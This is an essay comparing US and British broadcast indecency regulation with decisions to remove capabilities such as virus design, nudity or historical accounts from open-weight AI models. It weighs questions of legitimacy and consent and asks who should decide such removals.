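One afternoon in October 1973, a New York radio station owned by the Pacifica Foundation played "Filthy Words", a routine by the comedian George Carlin about words nobody could say on the air. A man who heard it while driving with his young son complained to the FCC. He wrote that he could perhaps understand selling the record for private use, but not broadcasting it. Pacifica knew of no other complaint. The FCC ruled the broadcast indecent and placed the ruling in the station's licence file, but imposed no penalty.

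The FCC defined indecency as language that describes sexual or excretory activities or organs in a patently offensive way, at times when children may well be listening. Indecency is a much wider category than obscenity because the material does not have to appeal to prurient interest. The FCC judges offensiveness by "contemporary community standards for the broadcast medium", a single standard for the whole country.

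The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's ruling by five votes to four in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that broadcasts enter the home, where people have a right to be left alone, and that a warning at the start does not help someone who tunes in halfway through. Even children too young to read can hear a broadcast. A bookshop can turn a child away and still serve adults, but a radio station in 1973 could keep Carlin's monologue from children only by "restricting the expression at its source".

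The majority stressed that its decision was narrow. It compared indecency to a nuisance, which may be a good thing in the wrong place, "like a pig in the parlor instead of the barnyard". The FCC had likewise said it wanted to move such language to other hours rather than forbid it.

AI models hardly intrude on anyone, since they only respond to requests, but Stevens's point about children applies better. A hosted service can try to find out whether a user is a child, but a developer who publishes weights cannot tell who is using the model, just as a radio station cannot tell who is listening.

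### From an all-day ban to a late-night safe harbour

The FCC, Congress and the courts took eight years to settle when stations could broadcast indecent material. In 1987 the FCC warned stations that 10 p.m. might not be late enough, since many children were still listening, and suggested midnight. The next year a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the FCC's rulings against two late broadcasts because the FCC had counted teenagers in the whole radio audience instead of those who listened to the stations involved.

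Two months later Congress told the FCC to enforce the ban 24 hours a day. The appeals court struck down the all-day ban in 1991 because the FCC had to leave some reasonable period for indecent material. Congress then allowed such material from midnight to 6 a.m., or from 10 p.m. on public stations that went off the air by midnight.

Buckley wrote for the seven-judge majority in *Action for Children's Television v. Federal Communications Commission* (1995), with four judges dissenting. The majority considered viewing figures showing that about 21 percent of teenagers watched broadcast television between 11 and 11:30 p.m., compared with 15.2 percent between 11:30 p.m. and 1 a.m. and 4.8 percent just before 2 a.m. At 1 a.m. the television was still on in 23 percent of American homes, so adults could still watch late-night programs. The majority accepted midnight as the cutoff but did not call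 it the only acceptable hour. Both audiences shrank as the night went on, and the majority left Congress to judge where to draw the line.

They objected, however, that nobody had given a good reason for letting some public stations start two hours before everyone else, so they gave all stations the earlier hour. The safe harbour of 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. therefore exists because Congress wrote an exception it could not justify, and nobody had found that 10 p.m. was the right time.

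Even so, the FCC's process compares well with how Stability AI set the filter for Stable Diffusion. The FCC had to publish its audience figures, broadcasters could challenge them, and a court threw out decisions that lacked reasons. Stability AI gave no reasons for either of its thresholds.

### Blocking in the household

A safe harbour still restricts everyone, because an adult who works nights misses any programme confined to late hours to protect children. The V-chip, which Congress required in most new television sets under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, leaves the choice to each household. The broadcaster sends a rating with the programme, a parent chooses a level, and the set blocks anything rated above it. Somebody still has to rate the programmes, which the television industry does itself in the United States, so parents can decide how strict to be only on a scale that others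 have drawn up.

The same Act contained two rules for cable television that led to *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000; opinions on FindLaw). Section 504 required cable companies to block any channel free of charge for a household that asked. Section 505 required them either to scramble channels devoted mainly to sex completely for households that had not ordered them, or to show those channels only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

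Cable companies already scrambled these channels, but often so badly that children in homes that had not paid could sometimes see or hear parts of the programmes. Better equipment was expensive, so most companies (69 percent in one survey) moved the channels to late at night. Households had been watching 30 to 50 percent of adult programming before 10 p.m., so many paying customers lost programmes they wanted.

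A court order suspended section 505 for over a year while Playboy challenged it, which left blocking on request as the only protection. Fewer than 0.5 percent of cable subscribers asked for blocking. The government took this as proof that blocking on request did not work.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, saw three possible explanations: blocking might be ineffective, the companies might not have told customers about it, or few families might have had a problem with stray pictures. The government had to prove that blocking was ineffective, and it had not. It estimated that 39 million homes with 29.5 million children could receive the stray signals but never checked how many did. Kennedy called the evidence a draw at best and held that free expression wins in a draw. Under the ruling, the government may not take a channel away from willing viewers if the company can block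 it in the homes that object.

Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented with three others, thought the dispute was about defaults. Under either rule, an adult could have the channel or refuse it. The rules differed only for a household that did nothing, which section 505 protected and section 504 did not. Breyer worried about children whose parents were at work or unaware of the problem. To use section 504, a parent had to know about the right, notice what the child was watching, get through to the cable company, wait for someone to install a device, and perhaps start again when it failed.

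Breyer also pointed out that if more than 6 percent of subscribers asked for blocking, the cost would force Playboy off the air. Blocking on request could therefore keep the channel available to willing viewers only if few people used it. Kennedy replied that nothing suggested so many would ask, and that Playboy was willing to bear the cost.

Breyer gives the more realistic account of what busy parents do, but his argument does not support removing an ability from a model either, because Section 505 let any adult get the channel by ordering it. The equivalent for an image model is a filter that stays on until an adult turns it off, like the one that came with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

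| Control | Who decides for a household | What a willing adult loses | Closest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at all hours | The regulator | The programme, at any hour | Removing the ability from published weights |
| Safe harbour from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | The regulator | The programme, in the daytime and evening | None for weights, though a hosted service can make exceptions for some users |
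| Scrambling unless the household orders the channel | The household, by ordering | Nothing, if scrambling works | A filter that is on until an adult turns it off |
| Blocking on request, or the V-chip | The household, by blocking | Nothing | A filter that is off until someone turns it on |

Kennedy's preference for blocking applies only where blocking is feasible and effective. Blocking can be both on a hosted service, but a teenager can delete a filter supplied with open weights, so a parent who relies on that filter has less protection than a parent with a working cable box. However, Kennedy did not require blocking to be perfect, and he accepted that some children would see stray pictures under either rule.

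### One campaign group and a national standard

The FCC's standard was supposed to reflect the whole broadcast audience, but the agency learned what offended people mainly from their complaints. According to Mediaweek figures quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Activists Dominate Content Complaints*, the FCC received fewer than 350 indecency complaints a year in 2000 and 2001, roughly 14,000 in 2002, and more than 240,000 in 2003. Its chairman, Michael Powell, told Congress that these numbers showed a dramatic rise in public concern. Radio World (2004) quotes him telling broadcasters that "the increase in enforcement is in response to public complaints".

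Mediaweek then obtained an FCC estimate that the Parents Television Council, a campaign group, had filed 99.8 percent of the complaints received in 2003, according to Overlawyered's *A machine built for complaining* (2004). That would leave about 480 from everyone else.

According to TVWeek's *PTC E-Mails Generate Results* (2004), the group's 24 employees monitored programmes and sent e-mail alerts to almost a million members. The FCC's figures for early 2005, reported in Next TV's *Broadcast Complaints Down, FCC Says*, show the effect of one alert. Of 157,016 complaints in three months, more than 138,000 arrived in January, when the group was campaigning against a single episode of the crime series *Without a Trace*.

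The group's share in 2004 is less certain. CNN Money (2004) repeats Mediaweek's finding that the group also filed nearly all of that year's complaints, apart from about 530,000 over the Super Bowl halftime show in which Janet Jackson's breast was exposed. CNN Money put the year's total at more than a million, which leaves about 470,000 for the group. But in mid-October TVWeek had credited it with more than 100,000, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The FCC admitted that it lacked the resources for a full count, according to Fox News' *TV Watchdogs Bark About Indecency*.

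The Parents Television Council answered that every complaint came from a concerned person. That is a fair reply to the charge that the complaints were fake, since people are entitled to organise. But even if a different person sent each complaint in 2003, fewer than one American in a thousand complained. The number of complaints measured how well one group could mobilise its members and was almost no guide to what the average viewer thought. Stability AI loosened its filter after hearing from its own users, who were just as unlikely to be representative of the people affected.

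MediaPost's *FCC Goes Lame, Ducks Indecency Complaints* describes several complaints that the FCC rejected. The group's executive director then asked by what community standard the material was not offensive, and the FCC had no survey it could use to answer him.

### A change of policy without notice

The Parents Television Council also helped change the rule. In January 2003 the singer Bono used a swear word on live television while accepting a Golden Globe. The FCC's enforcement staff dismissed the complaints, in line with years of decisions that a single passing swear word was not indecent. The group appealed to the commissioners, who granted its application in March 2004 and held that even one use of the word could break the law.

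The commissioners then applied the new policy to programmes that had aired before it existed. They ruled against Fox over remarks by Cher and Nicole Richie at two live award shows. They also fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, more than $1.2 million in total, for an episode of *NYPD Blue* that showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds.

In *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc., et al* (2012), all eight participating Supreme Court justices sided with the broadcasters because people must be able to know what the law forbids before the government punishes them for it. Under the FCC's 2001 guidance, the brevity of a reference counted against a finding of indecency. The government pointed out that it had not fined Fox, but the justices noted that the FCC could still hold its indecency finding against the company later.

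The Court decided *Fox* only on whether broadcasters had fair notice of the stricter policy. It did not say whether the policy violated free speech, declined to reconsider *Pacifica*, and left the FCC free to change its policy again. A regulator can therefore satisfy *Fox* by announcing its standard in advance, even if the standard is bad.

### Content enforcement in 2026

The FCC's recent disputes over content have been about politics more than sex. Jacobson (2026), in *Carr’s FCC ABCs*, reports that in June 2026 the agency was considering whether ABC's talk show *The View* should keep its exemption from the rule requiring stations to give rival candidates equal time. In October, its chairman, Brendan Carr, targeted stations that had broadcast fabricated election polls, according to Rowe (2026), in *FCC head Brendan Carr targets broadcasters for airing false polls*.

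The FCC had also begun an unusual early review of ABC's broadcast licences. *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech* (PBS News, 2026) reports that a lawyer for the network compared the review to a looming guillotine and said it was already affecting editorial decisions weeks before the midterm elections. A court had halted the review by the end of November, according to *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026).

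The FCC's authority over licences rests on the "public interest", a standard the justices in *Red Lion* called broad but adequate. *Carr Defends Severs as Gomez Seeks Hard Limits on FCC* (Coats, 2026) reports that FCC commissioner Anna Gomez now wants the term defined. Coats also notes that the agency was meanwhile preparing another vote that relies on the same standard.

Congress gave the government this power to stop stations from interfering with each other's signals, and regulators have since used it against swearing and in disputes over news coverage. If lawmakers give an agency power over what developers remove from models, they should expect later officials to apply vague wording in the law in ways its drafters did not intend.

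### British standards and audience research

British law also sets one national standard for broadcasters, but the communications regulator, Ofcom, does more to find out what the public thinks. The Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to ensure that broadcasters apply "generally accepted standards" that protect the public from offensive and harmful material. Television channels may not show material unsuitable for children before 9 p.m., a limit known as the watershed. Some channels may show stronger films earlier if viewers have to enter a PIN, so Ofcom relaxes the restriction at the source when the receiver has a working lock.

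Ofcom commissions research to learn what the public generally accepts. In its studies of offensive language, people from across the United Kingdom rate the strength of words and discuss how time, channel and context affect their views. Ofcom publishes the ratings so that broadcasters can consult them before they air a programme, which also helps with the problem of fair notice in *Fox*.

A large number of complaints does not always lead to an investigation. In 2020 more than 24,000 people complained about a dance inspired by Black Lives Matter on *Britain's Got Talent*, and Ofcom decided that the dance did not warrant one.

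A developer could copy Ofcom's research more easily than the rest of the system. Ofcom consults people in one country, and they can vote for the legislators who gave it its powers. It can also repeat its studies as attitudes change, whereas weights published in 2026 will still reflect that year's attitudes when people run them years later.

### When the willing user is the danger

Kennedy's argument for blocking depends on who needs protection. A family that blocks Playboy's channel gets all the protection it wanted, even if all its neighbors watch. The V-chip likewise works because the person who sets it is responsible for the child it protects.

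Blocking at the receiver does not protect a woman whose neighbour uses an image model to make a fake nude picture of her. The filter would have to run on the neighbour's computer, and the neighbour, who wants the picture, could switch it off. So could someone who wants a model to explain how to spread a virus. In such cases only a control that the user cannot switch off would protect anyone. Developers of open-weight models can therefore either remove the ability, however imperfectly, or not publish the weights.

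## Does removal need wider consent than filtering?

Removing an ability may be the only way to protect other people from someone who misuses an open-weight model, but it also affects a medical illustrator in Lagos who means no harm. A filter on a hosted service is easier to confine and to correct. This suggests an argument that removal needs the agreement of more people than filtering does:

1. Anyone who makes a decision for people who can neither get away from it nor undo it owes them a justification.
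2. A developer who removes an ability from published weights makes such a decision for users in every country.
3. An operator who adds a filter decides only for its own users, and can change the filter later.
4. Removal therefore needs a justification that a wider range of people can accept.

The argument concludes with justification because literal consent is out of reach. No developer can ask everybody who might one day download a file.

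### Consent across borders

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, considered the same difficulty for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. On their account, a legitimate institution has the right to rule, and people have a reason to comply even with rules they think mistaken, as members of a club do once they have agreed to its rules. They examine three possible sources of this right and find each inadequate:

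- **All states consent.** Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring their consent would give tyrannies a veto.
- **Democratic states consent.** This matters, and without it an institution is presumably illegitimate. But weak states often can't afford to stay out, and democratic governments answer to their own citizens, not to foreigners.
- **Everyone in the world has an equal say.** There is no global public that regularly debates common questions, and there are no institutions through which it could decide them.

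Giving every government a veto would work badly for AI models too. A government that was secretly building biological weapons could block a developer from removing methods for working with viruses. If the veto applied to what stayed in the model instead, the Chinese government could have information about the Tiananmen protests removed.

Buchanan and Keohane propose a less demanding standard. An institution has a stronger claim to rule if it does not persistently violate the least controversial human rights, if no feasible alternative would bring significantly greater benefits, and if its conduct matches its declared aims. It must also give public reasons for its important policies, release the information outsiders need to judge it, and be open to revising its standards. Lefkowitz (2016) similarly argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can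 have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a fair agreement.

Developers could apply much of this standard to removal. They would have to ask whether a filter could bring the same benefit with fewer drawbacks, and whether the removal achieves its declared aim. If a company removes nudity from a model to prevent fake nudes, but users can reverse the removal in minutes, the company would struggle to show that it achieves that aim. However, Buchanan and Keohane were writing about institutions that states create. Bernstein (2011) argues in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* that what legitimacy requires depends partly on the communities that must accept an institution's authority, so a company cannot assume that a standard for the World Trade Organization is enough for its own users.

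### Who has a claim to be heard

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone a decision might affect should have a vote on it, through representatives. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, survey this view and milder ones. The milder views include giving people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them, or only requiring the decision-maker to consider their interests. Many of the scholars they discuss also apply the principle to companies and individuals.

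A rival principle gives a vote only to people who are subject to a law. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in its best version and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle. Removing an ability from a model affects people without subjecting them to a rule. A Brazilian artist, for example, loses the model's help but can still draw nudes by hand. The argument for wider consent therefore needs some version of the all-affected principle.

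That principle may apply too widely. Fung and Gray recall the political scientist Robert Dahl's friend in Latin America, who suggested half-seriously that people there should be able to vote in American elections. They also describe a novel in which a Texas billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which improves the climate in some countries and worsens it in others. Publishing a powerful open model is similar, because one private actor decides and people everywhere may feel the effects. They may feel them whether or not the developer removed anything first, so if people abroad deserve a say in which capabilities are removed, they also deserve one in which are kept.

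### Releasing an ability is irreversible too

The most serious objection to the argument is that someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to start may never have used the model, and could not have avoided the danger by choosing another one. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain that developers alone decide what to release, and call each new open-weight model an "uncontrolled experiment on the public". They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss, without presenting comparable safety tests.

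Releasing an ability is harder to reverse than removing one, because nobody can recall the released copies of the model. The argument's first premise therefore applies more strongly to releasing a dangerous ability than to removing it. If both needed everyone's agreement, developers could do neither, and would have to keep models with dangerous abilities on their own servers.

This asymmetry favours caution when the facts are uncertain, but caution needs a limit, because almost any ability could hurt somebody. A sensible way to set one is to ask, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, what the release would add to the open models already available. Removing the ability to draw nudes prevents little harm if several open models can already do it, whereas removing the ability to help design a virus may prevent a great deal if no open model has it.

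### Does a developer owe anyone an ability?

Another objection is that a developer wrongs nobody by leaving out an ability it never promised. A novelist needs no permission to write a book without sex scenes. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution must provide something merely because it has the resources and nobody else is providing it. A company does not have a duty to train a model on anatomical pictures just because it could.

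The objection defeats the claim that anyone has a right to a particular ability from a particular developer, but it leaves three matters unsettled. A developer that leaves out an ability can still mislead people who rely on the model, as when Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave false answers about health. It therefore has a duty to be honest about the omission, even if it had no duty to include the ability. Leading developers that agree to omit the same thing also have much more power over users than a single novelist has over readers. And when a government orders the removal, it exercises public power and needs a public justification.

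Companies sometimes say they are acting for humanity, and the comparison with the novelist fits them less well when they do. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, argue that such companies have influence because of their expertise and market position, but that nobody has authorised them to decide on other people's behalf. A developer needs no one's authority to say that it chose not to build something, but it needs more than expertise and market position to say that the world should not have it.

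### Rival models as an exit

The second premise assumes that users cannot leave or undo the decision. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask when a model's built-in limits coerce its users. They argue that an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for you does not coerce you if you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop yourself, just as a supermarket does not coerce you by selling only vegan food. But if everyone has to shop through that assistant, its maker may be coercing you.

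By this test, removal coerces few people as long as other developers publish models with the missing ability, or somebody shares a restored copy. But switching is easier for some users than for others. An illustrator who cannot get a model to draw a nude figure will notice and can look for another model. A student who reads an incomplete history of a massacre has no reason to look, because nothing in the answer shows that part of it is missing.

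When users can easily switch to an unrestricted model, there is also less reason to remove a capability. If an illustrator can find such a model in ten minutes, so can most people who want to make fake nudes. The removal then needs little justification because it has little effect. The removal of dangerous biology capabilities is harder to undo, so it is more effective but also harder for legitimate researchers to get around.

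### Filters that reach as far as removal

The third premise is true of a small operator's filter but not of a dominant operator's. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points out that the guardrails of a few leading companies already affect what people around the world can say and find out. He compares this with social media, which many people found useful while disputing the companies' right to set the rules. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), he makes the same criticism of the document in which Anthropic sets out the values of its model Claude. People use Claude in dozens of countries, but a team in San Francisco chose those values, and Abiri argues that publishing them does not make the company accountable to its users.

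A filter can restrict more people than a removal. Suppose a hosted service with 500 million users takes six months to correct a filter that blocks breast-cancer diagrams. Its users lose 250 million user-years of access. If a removal leaves an open model with 20 million users unable to provide those diagrams for three years, its users lose 60 million user-years, less than a quarter as much.

Even so, developers can apply a filter differently to different users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several ways for developers to respond when people disagree about what a model should produce, such as refusing the request, following the median view of some group, or adapting the answer to each user. A developer who uses filters can do any of these, but one who has removed a capability can no longer adapt answers for users who want it.

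*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) bases the legitimacy of contested decisions on contestable procedures, public reasons, a record of dissent and a way to revise the result. A developer can offer the first three as easily for a removal as for a filter, but revising a removal is usually slower. The third premise should therefore concern how many people a decision affects and how soon someone can correct it, whichever technique the developer used. By that measure, removal often needs wider justification than filtering, but a filter on a dominant service can need wider justification than a removal from a little-used model.

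### Harm and offence

The justification a removal needs depends partly on what it prevents. John Stuart Mill held that society may use power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* reads harm as a direct violation of someone's rights, which excludes most speech that people find merely disgusting. In Mill's example, a writer may claim in print that corn dealers starve the poor, but may not say so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, where the same claim is dangerous.

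A model's weights contain no information about the setting in which it is used, so removal applies equally to words meant for a newspaper and words meant for a mob. Removal also differs from the usual way of restricting speech. According to the encyclopedia, a government can punish people for what they have said but can hardly stop them from saying it, whereas it can take motorbikes off the market. Removing an ability from a model is more like taking motorbikes off the market, although people can still write and draw without the model.

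Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, accepted both harm and serious offence as reasons for criminal laws. Simester and von Hirsch (2002) quote both principles in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*. A law against harm needs to be effective, and there should probably be no other means that is as effective "at no greater cost to other values". A law against offence should probably be necessary to prevent it. Feinberg also considered how easily people can avoid the offensive thing, how much it matters to the person doing it, and whether that person could do it elsewhere. Pornography is less offensive in an adult cinema than on a billboard because people have to go in to see it. A picture that a model draws only on request is even easier to avoid.

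Simester and von Hirsch think Feinberg's principle is too broad, because it would allow a ban on begging if enough people found beggars sufficiently irritating. They argue that offensive conduct must also wrong somebody before it can be banned. A stranger's bright orange tie may annoy you, but the stranger has no duty to dress to your taste. A fake nude of a real woman does wrong her, since people have a claim not to be deliberately demeaned. It is much harder to say what wrong an artist in Lisbon does to someone in another country who will never see the drawing.

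These philosophers were discussing what the state may forbid or punish. A company that leaves nudity out of a model punishes nobody, so its reasons can be weaker than a legislature's. But the same distinctions are useful for judging whether the company is protecting victims or enforcing a preference.

### Three cases

Three questions help to test a proposed removal: whom the ability harms, whether a local filter would prevent that harm, and whether people would still disagree if they all knew the facts. The last question matters because better evidence can settle only some disputes. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes disagreements that facts cannot resolve because people disagree partly about which facts matter.

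**Design of dangerous viruses.** An epidemic can kill people in any country, whether or not they use AI. A filter in Norway does not protect Norwegians from a virus made elsewhere. Hardly anyone who knew the facts would want strangers to be able to start an epidemic. Siddiqui and colleagues treat detailed instructions for making human pathogens more lethal as something a model should never provide. But they note that vaccine developers need virology. People who agreed on every fact could still disagree about how much vaccine research to give up for a small reduction in risk, especially if some of them lived where outbreaks are common. The case for removal is therefore strong for a narrow set of methods and much weaker for virology as a whole.

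Nude images in art and medicine, such as life drawings and anatomical plates, harm nobody. A school or family that dislikes nudity can use a filter, and people who knew all the facts would still disagree about whether nude pictures are indecent. A developer therefore has little reason to impose one view on every country by removing a model's ability to produce nudity. Fake nudes of real people are different because they have identifiable victims and the person making them can delete a filter. But both uses draw on much the same ability, so a developer has to ask how many fake nudes a removal would prevent, and whether it could target the copying of real faces instead.

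**An account of a political massacre** may embarrass officials, but embarrassment does not violate their rights. Mill thought writers should be free to accuse corn dealers in print, even though the accusation could cost the dealers money. Unrest is a more serious concern, but a government that fears it can restrict services in its own country, justifiably or not, without changing what people read abroad. Full information would settle much of the dispute about what happened, and removing the account from a model would withhold that information.

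Buchanan and Keohane's list of the least controversial human rights includes physical security, liberty and subsistence, but not access to history, so their minimum standard would not rule out this removal. Their demand for openness is more useful, because they presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it, as a government does when it hides a massacre. Even a worldwide vote might not justify the removal. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that democracy should limit what voters may decide, however many can vote. Hiding facts that later voters need seems a good candidate for such a limit, though this is an inference from his general argument.

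### A simple inequality

The comparison between preventing harm and losing lawful uses can be written as an inequality. A removal is worthwhile only if:

T × a × (1 − f) × e > n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + …

The left side is the harm that only removal prevents:

- T is the total harm that people would be expected to do with the model's ability.
- a is the share of that harm that would not happen anyway with other models or sources.
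- f is the share of the remainder that a filter would prevent.
- e is the share of what is then left that removal prevents, allowing for people who restore the ability.

The right side adds up the losses in each country. For each country, n is the number of lawful users who would lose the ability and have no easy substitute, and v is their average loss beyond what they would lose with a filter.

All the numbers below are invented. One point is the loss to a person who goes without a useful tool for a year. For viruses, T is 5 million points, based on an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that would cause a loss of 50 billion points. In country A, 200,000 people would each lose half a point if the model could not draw nudity, a total of 100,000 points. The massacre took place in country B, and few people in country C want nude pictures.

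| Invented figures | Virus design | Nudity | Massacre account |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, total harm | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| a, share that other sources would not cause anyway | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| f, share a filter prevents | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| e, share of the rest that removal prevents | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Harm only removal prevents** | **900,000** | **14,000** | **1,250** |
| Loss in country A | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
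| Loss in country B | 100,000 | 50,000 | 490,000 |
| Loss in country C | 100,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| **Total loss** | **300,000** | **150,000** | **600,000** |
| Is removal worthwhile? | Yes | No | No |

The result for nudity depends mostly on what other models can do. Suppose opinions of nudity stayed the same, but this were the first model able to draw nudes (a = 1) and few people could restore the ability (e = 0.8). Removal would then prevent 560,000 points of harm. Lawful users would have no substitute, but even if their loss tripled to 450,000 points, removal would be worthwhile.

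For viruses, the least certain input is the chance of an epidemic. If that chance is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, removal prevents only 90,000 points of harm and is no longer worthwhile. A developer can make the result less sensitive to this uncertainty by removing less. If a narrower removal prevented the same harm but researchers lost only 30,000 points, it would be worthwhile at either probability.

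The result can also depend on whether mere dislike counts as harm. Suppose 100 million adults in country C dislike strangers abroad being able to draw nudes, and each person's dislike is a tenth of a point. That adds 10 million points to T. A filter in country C can't stop people elsewhere from making these pictures, so f is 0 for this part, and removal prevents 10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 200,000 points of dislike, which outweighs the artists' and doctors' losses. Simester and von Hirsch call a similar result "aesthetic majoritarianism", and their requirement that somebody suffer a wrong would exclude it.

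Whoever estimates the inputs also has a lot of power. A government could justify removing the massacre account by claiming that the account would cause a civil war with a loss of 50 million points, since removal would then prevent a loss of 625,000 points. Officials who want to hide the massacre have a reason to choose a high figure. The inequality also adds up losses across people, so a large benefit to many could outweigh the destruction of something essential to a few. The inequality is better used to reject removals that fail even on favourable assumptions than to approve every removal that passes.

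People in different countries will give v different values, and some removals stay justified over a wider range of those values than others. On the first set of figures, the narrow virus removal prevents 30 times as much harm as it causes, so someone who values the lost research ten times as highly should still accept it. Removing nudity has no such margin. Steingrüber and Baum worry that everyone affected by an AI system might agree only on standards too minimal to regulate it. This is less of a problem for published weights, because the operators of hosted services can add filters for whatever else their users or governments want.

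## Who could decide legitimately, and by what procedure?

Whether removing a capability looks worthwhile depends largely on who estimates the harm the removal would prevent and the value of what users would lose. Developers now make these estimates. Legislatures and courts, expert bodies, panels of the public, or the users and communities that adapt a model could make them instead, or share the work. Five criteria help compare these groups: whether they understand the subject (competence), reflect the people affected (representation), answer to those people (accountability), have authority over everyone who gets the weights (reach across borders), and can act before a release (speed).

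### Five possible decision-makers

Developers know their own models best. Only they can filter the data before training, and they can revise their decisions quickly, as Stability AI did when it loosened its filter within about two weeks. But a company answers to its owners and customers, not to someone like a medical illustrator who downloads free weights. Some people in the industry accept this. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), five of whose seven authors worked at Anthropic, describes a growing consensus that developers should not be the only ones to decide how language models behave.

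Legislatures and courts have the best claim to settle conflicts between rights, such as an artist's freedom and a victim's privacy, because voters can replace legislators and courts must give reasons that a higher court can check. But their authority stops at the border, while removing a capability also affects people in other countries. Governments also have an interest in some removals, as the Chinese rules on political answers show. Legislatures are also slow. In mid-2026 the best open-weight model was only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills, so a parliament that spent two years on a single capability would probably finish after several open models had it. Legislatures are better suited to setting rules in advance than to ruling on each release. Britain has not yet set such rules. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science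 and Trade Committee in November 2026, listed gaps in the country's approach, including the definition of acceptable risk, independent verification of safety claims, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

Decisions about dangerous viruses are hard to make well without expert bodies. A virologist can judge whether leaving out one family of viruses would hinder an attacker, and can study details that nobody should publish. But knowledge of virology isn't enough to decide how much delay to a vaccine is worth accepting for a small reduction in the chance of an epidemic. A committee drawn from a few rich countries might also overlook losses elsewhere, such as those to researchers who study cassava viruses. On nudity, American courts have had difficulty establishing community standards, which suggests that there may be little relevant expertise to draw on.

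Panels of the public are meant to provide the representation that experts lack. Organisers choose members by lot or by quota, give them evidence, and ask for a recommendation. The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance. Panel members have no career or product to protect. However, nobody can vote them out, and whoever chooses the questions and briefing material strongly influences the recommendation. A worldwide panel would also have few members from most countries. If 1,000 members were drawn in proportion to population, a country of eight million people would have one seat.

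The remaining option is to let people adapt models for themselves. *Community Models*, a project of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, aims to let communities shape how a model behaves. A hospital, a religious school and a life-drawing class could then each have the model they want without having to persuade the others. This works well for matters of taste but fails when the danger is to outsiders, because a community that wants to make fake nudes can adapt a model too. Communities also find it much easier to add a restriction than to restore knowledge that the developer filtered out.

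| Candidate | Competence | Representation | Accountability | Reach across borders | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | High on the model, uneven on its effects | Low | To owners, customers and local law | Everyone who uses the weights | Days to months |
| Legislatures and courts | Low on technique, high on weighing rights | Good for their own citizens | Elections and appeals | Their own territory, though companies may apply a large market's rules everywhere | Years |
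| Expert bodies | High in their own field | Low | To whoever appoints them | Wide if several countries take part | Weeks to months |
| Panels of the public | Depends on the briefing | Good if the sample is large and fair | Weak | Wide, but their advice binds nobody | Months |
| Users and communities | High on their own needs | Good for their own members | To their members | Only people who use their copy | Days, for those with the skill |

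The candidates have different weaknesses, which is a reason to divide the decision among them. Elected bodies can decide which harms are serious enough to justify a removal. Experts can work out which data or abilities contribute to those harms, and panels can help establish how people value what they would lose. The developer can then carry out the removal, and communities can add their own restrictions. Dividing the work may lead participants to blame one another when something goes wrong. Since the developer still chooses whether to release the model, it should have to answer for the whole result.

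### What public input has changed so far

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis, an online deliberation platform, to ask about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic turned the results into a written "constitution" and fine-tuned a model to follow it. Huang and colleagues found that this model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as race and age, than a model trained on the company's own principles, and performed no worse in language or mathematics. They did not directly measure whether the model behaved as the participants wanted.

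For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and the participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random guessing would have scored 50 percent. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Two of these are among the subjects on which removing a capability worldwide would be most controversial.

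OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough. It had also chosen the prompts, and participants had to read English. The exercise is best described as consultation, because OpenAI made the final decisions.

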